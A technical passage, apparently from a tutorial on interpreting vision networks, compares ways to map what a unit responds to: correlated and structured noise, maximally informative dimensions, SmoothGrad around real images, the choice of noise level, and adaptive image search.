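| Correlation | SD of w·x | Images that switch the unit on | SD in other directions | Images for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
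| 0 | 1.0 | 0.3 in a million | 1.00 | 3 billion |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 6.5% | 0.95 | 600,000 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 24% | 0.71 | 2.1 million |
| 0.99 | 10.0 | 31% | 0.10 | 176 million |

A correlation of 0.1 cuts the number of images needed by a factor of about 5,000. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.99 barely increases the share of images that activate the unit, but it removes almost all the variance in the other 99 directions, so the correction amplifies the error in those directions.

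The choice of correlation also favours some units over others. If half the weights were −0.1, the filter would detect a difference between two groups of pixels. At a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of w·x would then be 0.71, so this noise would drive the unit less than white noise does.

Experimenters often use noise with the power spectrum of photographs, in which power falls roughly as the inverse square of spatial frequency. In an image 32 pixels wide, the finest pattern along one axis has 16 cycles and a sixteenth of the amplitude of the one-cycle pattern, so its error after the correction is 16 times as large. Experimenters can reduce this error by discarding the frequencies with the least power or by adding a small constant to the diagonal of Σ before inverting it, but the map then loses fine detail.

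If the weights are available, the correction is unnecessary because averaging the unit's gradients over the correlated images estimates E[∇r] directly, without inverting a matrix. Covariance analysis also works with correlated Gaussian noise. Sharpee and colleagues note that the relevant eigenvectors, once multiplied by Σ⁻¹, span the space of the unit's filters.

### Photographs and maximally informative dimensions

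With photographs, dividing out the covariance in the same way works for a linear response, such as a first-layer pre-activation, but generally fails after a nonlinearity. The covariance describes only how pairs of pixels vary together, and photographs have other regularities. For example, high contrast in one place often comes with high contrast nearby.

A two-pixel example isolates the problem. Let x₁ follow a standard normal distribution, and let x₂ = (x₁² − 1)/√2, so the second pixel is bright whenever the first is far from grey in either direction. Both pixels have variance 1 and their correlation is zero, so Σ is the identity matrix and the correction changes nothing. For a unit that computes ReLU(x₁), the average is (0.50, 0.28), which is 29 degrees away from the correct direction, (1, 0). The error arises because ReLU(x₁) equals ½x₁ + ½|x₁|, and |x₁| increases with x₂.

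Sharpee and colleagues derive the general form of this error for images that are nearly Gaussian. They multiply the Gaussian density by exp(δH(x)), where δ is small and H describes the departure from a Gaussian. For a filter w of length 1 and t = w·x, the corrected average is approximately

Σ⁻¹E[r x] ≈ c w + δE[(r − E[r′]t)∇H]

where c is a constant and r′ is the slope of the response. The bracket contains the part of the response that a straight line leaves out. If the response is linear, this part is constant and the error disappears. The error grows with the nonlinearity of the unit and with the departure of the images from a Gaussian.

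The error can be severe with photographs. Sharpee and colleagues simulated a neuron with one oriented filter and a threshold, and showed it 30-by-30-pixel patches of black-and-white photographs. They used the neuron's exact firing probabilities instead of random spikes, so neural noise could not affect the average. After the correction, the estimate was about 82 degrees away from the true filter (a dot product of about 0.14 with both scaled to length 1). The correction did recover the filter in a control with Gaussian noise of the same covariance.

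Their alternative is to look for *maximally informative dimensions*. It makes no assumption about the distribution of the images. With a network, the procedure for one filter is as follows:

1. Choose a candidate direction v and compute v·x for every photograph.
2. Divide the values into bins. For each bin, compute the share p of all photographs that fall in it and the share q of the unit's total activation that they produce.
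3. Add up q log₂(q/p) over the bins. The sum is zero if v·x gives no information about the response, and it grows as the two distributions separate.
4. Change v to increase the sum, and repeat.

The responses act as weights, so they must not be negative. Activations after a ReLU meet this condition, but pre-activations do not. Sharpee and colleagues follow the gradient of the information. To avoid getting stuck at a local maximum, they sometimes accept a step that lowers the information, but they do this less often as the search proceeds. One of the presented images is a good enough starting point.

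In the simulation above, this method reached a dot product of 0.920 from about 50,000 spikes, which takes about a million images at the neuron's average of 0.05 spikes per image. Another simulation used an auditory neuron that received recordings of English and Russian prose. The plain averages for the two languages differed, but the most informative directions were almost identical. Repeating the analysis with a second set of photographs is a similar check for a vision unit. Because a frozen network cannot adapt to the images, a change in direction larger than sampling error probably means that the unit depends on more filters than the analysis allowed for.

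No direction can provide more information than the complete image. For a network, the information in the complete image is the mean of (r/r̄) log₂(r/r̄), where r is the activation and r̄ is its mean. Dividing the information from one direction by this total shows how much one filter explains, but correlated pixels can make the ratio misleadingly high. For a simulated complex cell with two filters, the best single direction captured about 60 per cent of the information, and a random direction had a high probability of doing as well.

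For such a unit, the experimenter must optimise two directions together, which takes longer and roughly doubles the error for the same number of spikes. Searching for too few directions can give a result outside the space of the true filters. Sharpee and colleagues recommend the method for at most about ten directions, so it suits a unit with a few dominant filters better than one that combines hundreds.

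### Noise from a model of images

A third option is to build random images from patterns that are common in the training data. For handwritten digits, Borji and Lin described each of the 60,000 training images as a weighted sum of 960 Gabor wavelets, small striped patches at three scales, four orientations and two phases. They used principal component analysis to find the combinations of weights that vary most across the images. The first 250 components explained 96.1 per cent of the variance. To make a noise image, they drew a random value for each of these components, scaled it to the range seen in the data, and converted the result back into pixels. For the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, they used 1,520 wavelets and 600 components per colour channel.

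They gave the trained networks a million of these images and, as with white noise, averaged those that received each label. To their eyes, the averages resembled the classes better than before. As templates for classifying test images, however, they improved only on the digits:

| Templates | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| White-noise maps | 25.8% | 23.71% |
| Structured-noise maps | 35.5% | 21.67% |
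| Class means of the training images | 63.1% | 28.69% |

Part of the difference may come from sampling error. The number of random values per image falls from 784 to 250 for the digit noise, but only from 3,072 to 1,800 for the colour noise. Treating the colour channels separately may also hurt, because the three channels of a photograph are usually similar and drawing their components independently would give the noise unnatural colours.

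Borji and Lin also trained an autoencoder and a variational autoencoder, two kinds of network that can turn a few numbers into an image. They stopped training after two passes through the digits, so that the generated images would contain only faint traces of digits. About 100 of these images were enough for recognisable maps, compared with about 10,000 for white noise. The number of images needed fell roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions. The autoencoder builds each image from nine numbers, so 100 images is about 11 per dimension, compared with about 13 per dimension for 10,000 white-noise images of 784 pixels.

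The resemblance of these maps to digits is weak evidence about the network. Suppose a classifier outputs "7" whenever one pixel in the top bar is bright, and ignores all other pixels. With white noise, its map for 7 is a single bright pixel. With noise from a digit model, images in which that pixel is bright tend to have the rest of the bar bright too, so the map shows a whole bar. If the model produced perfect digits, every accurate classifier would give nearly the same map, the average 7. An increase from 25.8 to 35.5 per cent may therefore mean only that the maps have moved closer to the class means, which score 63.1 per cent without any network.

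Shuffling the labels does not expose this problem, because it removes the bar along with the pixel. A better control is to give the same noise to a second network that works differently, since any difference between the two maps beyond sampling error must come from the networks. Dividing out the covariance also helps, but only along the directions in which the noise varies. Noise built from 250 components in a 784-pixel image never varies along the other 534 directions, so the labels contain no information about them.

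Even with structured noise, some classes may not get a useful map. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the network labelled 484,047 of the million noise images as bags and three as sandals, so the map for sandals was the average of only three images.

The results on ImageNet were much weaker. Borji and Lin gave pretrained classifiers a million structured images and used the resulting maps to classify the 50,000 validation photographs. With 1,000 classes, guessing would get 50 right:

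| Network | Classes with at least one noise image | Photographs correct |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | 436 | 90 |
| ResNet101 | 461 | 76 |
| DenseNet201 | 2 | 59 |
| SqueezeNet | 1 | 52 |
| GoogLeNet | 1 | 51 |
| MnasNet | 78 | 41 |
| VGG19 | 6 | 37 |

ResNet152 has the best accuracy, at 0.18 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for chance. The number of correct answers from guessing would typically vary by about seven, so the two ResNets are clearly above chance and the others are not. SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet each gave all the noise the same label, so each has only one map and nothing to compare it with. Borji and Lin suggest that accuracy improves as more classes receive images, and they expect more samples to help. The ResNets fit this suggestion, but MnasNet had maps for 78 classes and did worse than DenseNet201, which had maps for two.

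The set-up may also have contributed to the poor results. The noise came from CIFAR-10 photographs and measured only 32 by 32 pixels. A ResNet shrinks its input by a factor of 32 in each direction, so its last convolutional layer had one position instead of the 49 it has for full-size images. Borji and Lin propose using full-size noise or retraining the classifiers on small images.

### Noise around a real image

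White noise varies around a uniform grey image. If the unit is silent there, the experimenter can centre the noise on a photograph x₀ to which it responds. The images become x₀ + σε, where ε is white noise with standard deviation 1. The mean response to them is a smoothed version of the unit's response f:

F(x₀) = E[f(x₀ + σε)]

To find its gradient, write y for the noisy image. Moving x₀ slightly changes the probability density at y at a rate of (y − x₀)/σ² times that density. Averaging the response with this extra factor gives

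∇F(x₀) = E[f(y)(y − x₀)]/σ² = E[f(x₀ + σε)ε]/σ

The response-weighted average of ε, divided by σ, is therefore the gradient of the smoothed response at the photograph. As with noise around grey, this holds for class labels, and if f has a gradient, averaging that gradient over the noisy images gives the same result.

Noise around a real image solves the problem with the earlier unit 0.1 u·x + ReLU(w·x − 5), where u and w are perpendicular and have length 1. With σ = 1, noise around grey gives the map 0.1u, which misses w. Around a photograph x₀ with w·x₀ = 6, the ReLU is on for 84 per cent of the noisy images, so the map is 0.1u + 0.84w.

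Adding noise to a real image is also a popular way to explain a classifier's individual decisions. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, started from the gradient of a class score, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the score but often looks speckled. They suspected that the gradient fluctuates with tiny changes to the image, and found that the derivatives for one pixel did change considerably when they altered a photograph by an amount too small to see. To reduce the speckle, they averaged the gradients over many noisy copies of the photograph.

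*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this average is the exact gradient of a smoothed model only if the gradients keep their signs. Averaging absolute values prevents cancellation, but the resulting map shows only that a pixel matters, not whether increasing its value raises or lowers the model's output.

A local linear explanation is a third way to obtain the same map. LIME, the best-known method of this kind, perturbs an input, records the responses and fits a simple model to them. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, studied a simplified version that draws Gaussian perturbations and fits a linear model by ordinary least squares. They prove that, for any invertible noise covariance Σ, the model's weights and the SmoothGrad average have the same limit, which is Σ⁻¹ times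 the covariance between the perturbed input and the response. The result does not cover standard LIME, which weights the samples by distance and may select only a few features.

Both methods converge to the same map, but the one that uses only responses needs more images than the one that uses gradients. In the bounds that Agarwal and colleagues derive, the number of samples needed grows with ln d for gradients and with d ln d for responses, where d is the number of input values. The two methods agreed with 100 perturbations in their experiments, but the inputs were tables with at most 15 columns. For a 224 by 224 colour image and a score that is linear near x₀, a response-weighted average over 50 noisy images would have an error about 55 times the length of the map.

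Without gradients, the practical solution is to vary fewer values. If the experimenter divides the photograph into a 14 by 14 grid and shifts each colour channel in each square by its own random amount, d falls to 588. Reducing the error to 10 per cent then takes about 59,000 images, but the map is only as detailed as the grid.

Subtracting the mean response matters even more here than with noise around grey, because the photograph produces a large constant response. Suppose the score is 10 at x₀, its gradient has length 1 and σ is 0.1. The constant part is then 100 times the variation caused by the noise, and without the subtraction the average needs about 10,000 times as many images to be equally accurate.

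### Choosing σ around a photograph

The noise level determines how large a neighbourhood the map describes. For a unit with the response ReLU(w·x − 5), the map is w times the following factors:

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 1 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph with w·x₀ = 4 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Photograph with w·x₀ = 6 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.54 |

Weak noise gives nearly the ordinary gradient, which is zero just below the unit's threshold, even though a slightly stronger pattern would switch the unit on. Strong noise gives almost the same map for both photographs. With intermediate noise, both maps show the filter but still differ from each other.

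Smilkov and colleagues recommend a σ of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 samples. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses 5 to 20 per cent and about 50 samples. In the normalised units of ImageNet classifiers, a σ of 20 per cent is about 0.9 for the red channel, which is nearly the contrast of a typical photograph.

The recommendation is based on how the maps look. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth, so they judged whether the highlighted pixels lay on the object, and found that the best σ varies from image to image. A tidier map is not necessarily more accurate, because the speckle might reflect how the classifier works. Agarwal and colleagues give a more objective reason to avoid very small values of σ. They prove that the rate at which the map changes between neighbouring photographs is at most the largest gradient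 divided by 2σ, so doubling σ halves this bound.

Changing σ can also change which pixels appear most important. Suppose the response is the sum of a slow wave in one pixel, sin(2πx₁), and a faster wave in another, sin(4πx₂). At x₀ = 0, the ordinary gradient for the second pixel is twice that for the first. Smoothing weakens the faster wave more, and once σ exceeds 0.11, the first pixel has the larger gradient. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that such reversals can occur in SmoothGrad-Squared, a variant based on squared gradients. A ranking of pixels is therefore weak evidence about the classifier unless it holds at several noise levels.

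Adding noise to a photograph also pushes pixels out of the valid range more often than adding it to a grey image. If a pixel of x₀ is white, half its noisy values are brighter than white, however small σ is. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes much of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to these out-of-range values, and adapts the sampling to avoid them. The formula for the smoothed gradient is still correct with such values, but the average then includes inputs that no image file could contain. Clipping the values prevents this but makes the noise non-Gaussian, so the weighted average no longer exactly equals the smoothed gradient.

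Each map describes the unit near one photograph, and combining maps from many photographs can again make them cancel. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a ball, which may be dark on a bright background or bright on a dark one. The gradients in these two cases have opposite signs. Comparing the maps individually or grouping similar ones is better than averaging them all.

### Adaptive search

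All the methods so far fix the distribution of images in advance. An adaptive, or closed-loop, search can reach images that a random sample would practically never contain. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) used a gradient-free search of this kind, called Stretch-and-Squeeze, to find very different images that produce similar responses in the same unit.

The main experiments used 77 output units of a ResNet50 trained to resist small adversarial changes. Each unit responds to one object category. A separate pretrained network turned lists of 4,096 numbers into images. For each unit, a first search found a reference image that strongly excites it. A second search started from random lists and generated 50 images per round for up to 500 rounds. It scored each image on its distance from the reference and on how well it preserved the unit's response. An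 image ranked above another if it was better on one score and no worse on the other, and the best 30 per cent determined where the next round searched.

The resulting images differed from the reference by an average distance of 271. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels with values between 0 and 1, this is a root-mean-square difference of 0.70 per value. The unit's response fell by only 34 per cent on average. With the goals reversed, the search found images almost four times closer to the reference, at a distance of 72, that lowered the response by 111 per cent, to below zero.

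A fixed noise set cannot easily reveal this contrast, because a random change to the reference mixes a great many directions, some that the unit tolerates and some that it does not. Averaging over such changes gives one gradient, which describes the slope near the reference but not how far the image can move before the response collapses. The search follows the tolerated directions over long distances, and most of the images it found produced responses as high as those of the top 0.1 per cent of natural images.

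The search can also measure distance in a hidden layer instead of in pixels. Maximising distance in pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast, while maximising it in a middle layer changed texture and colour. Using a deep layer produced changes such as a new viewpoint or several copies of the object. These descriptions are subjective, but a simple classifier could identify from the pixels which of the three layers the search had used. It was right more than 80 per cent of the time for the robust network and almost always for a standard ResNet50, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. A response-weighted average cannot produce a comparable result because it combines all the images that excite a unit into a single pattern.

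Tausani and colleagues compared the images found by their search with rotated, shifted and rescaled versions of the reference. The search images were further from the reference in pixel space than the most extreme of these transformations, but reduced the unit's response much less. Testing only the standard transformations would therefore underestimate how much change the unit tolerates.

This method takes more computing time and depends more on the image generator. One run of 500 rounds took about two minutes on a single graphics processor, so ten runs for each of 77 units in each of three layers would take about 77 hours. The generator also tends to produce natural-looking images. For the standard ResNet50, the results lacked the fine patterns that usually appear when researchers optimise images for such networks, and Tausani and colleagues attribute this to the generator. As with structured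 noise, a natural-looking result is therefore weak evidence that the unit itself responds most strongly to natural images.

Search and noise work well together. If the experimenter has no good example of an image that excites a unit, a search can produce a photograph-like one, and the experimenter can then add noise to it to measure which pixels the response depends on. An image from partway through the search works best, because close to a peak, changes in opposite directions both lower the response, so the average can be nearly blank and the response-weighted covariance is more informative.
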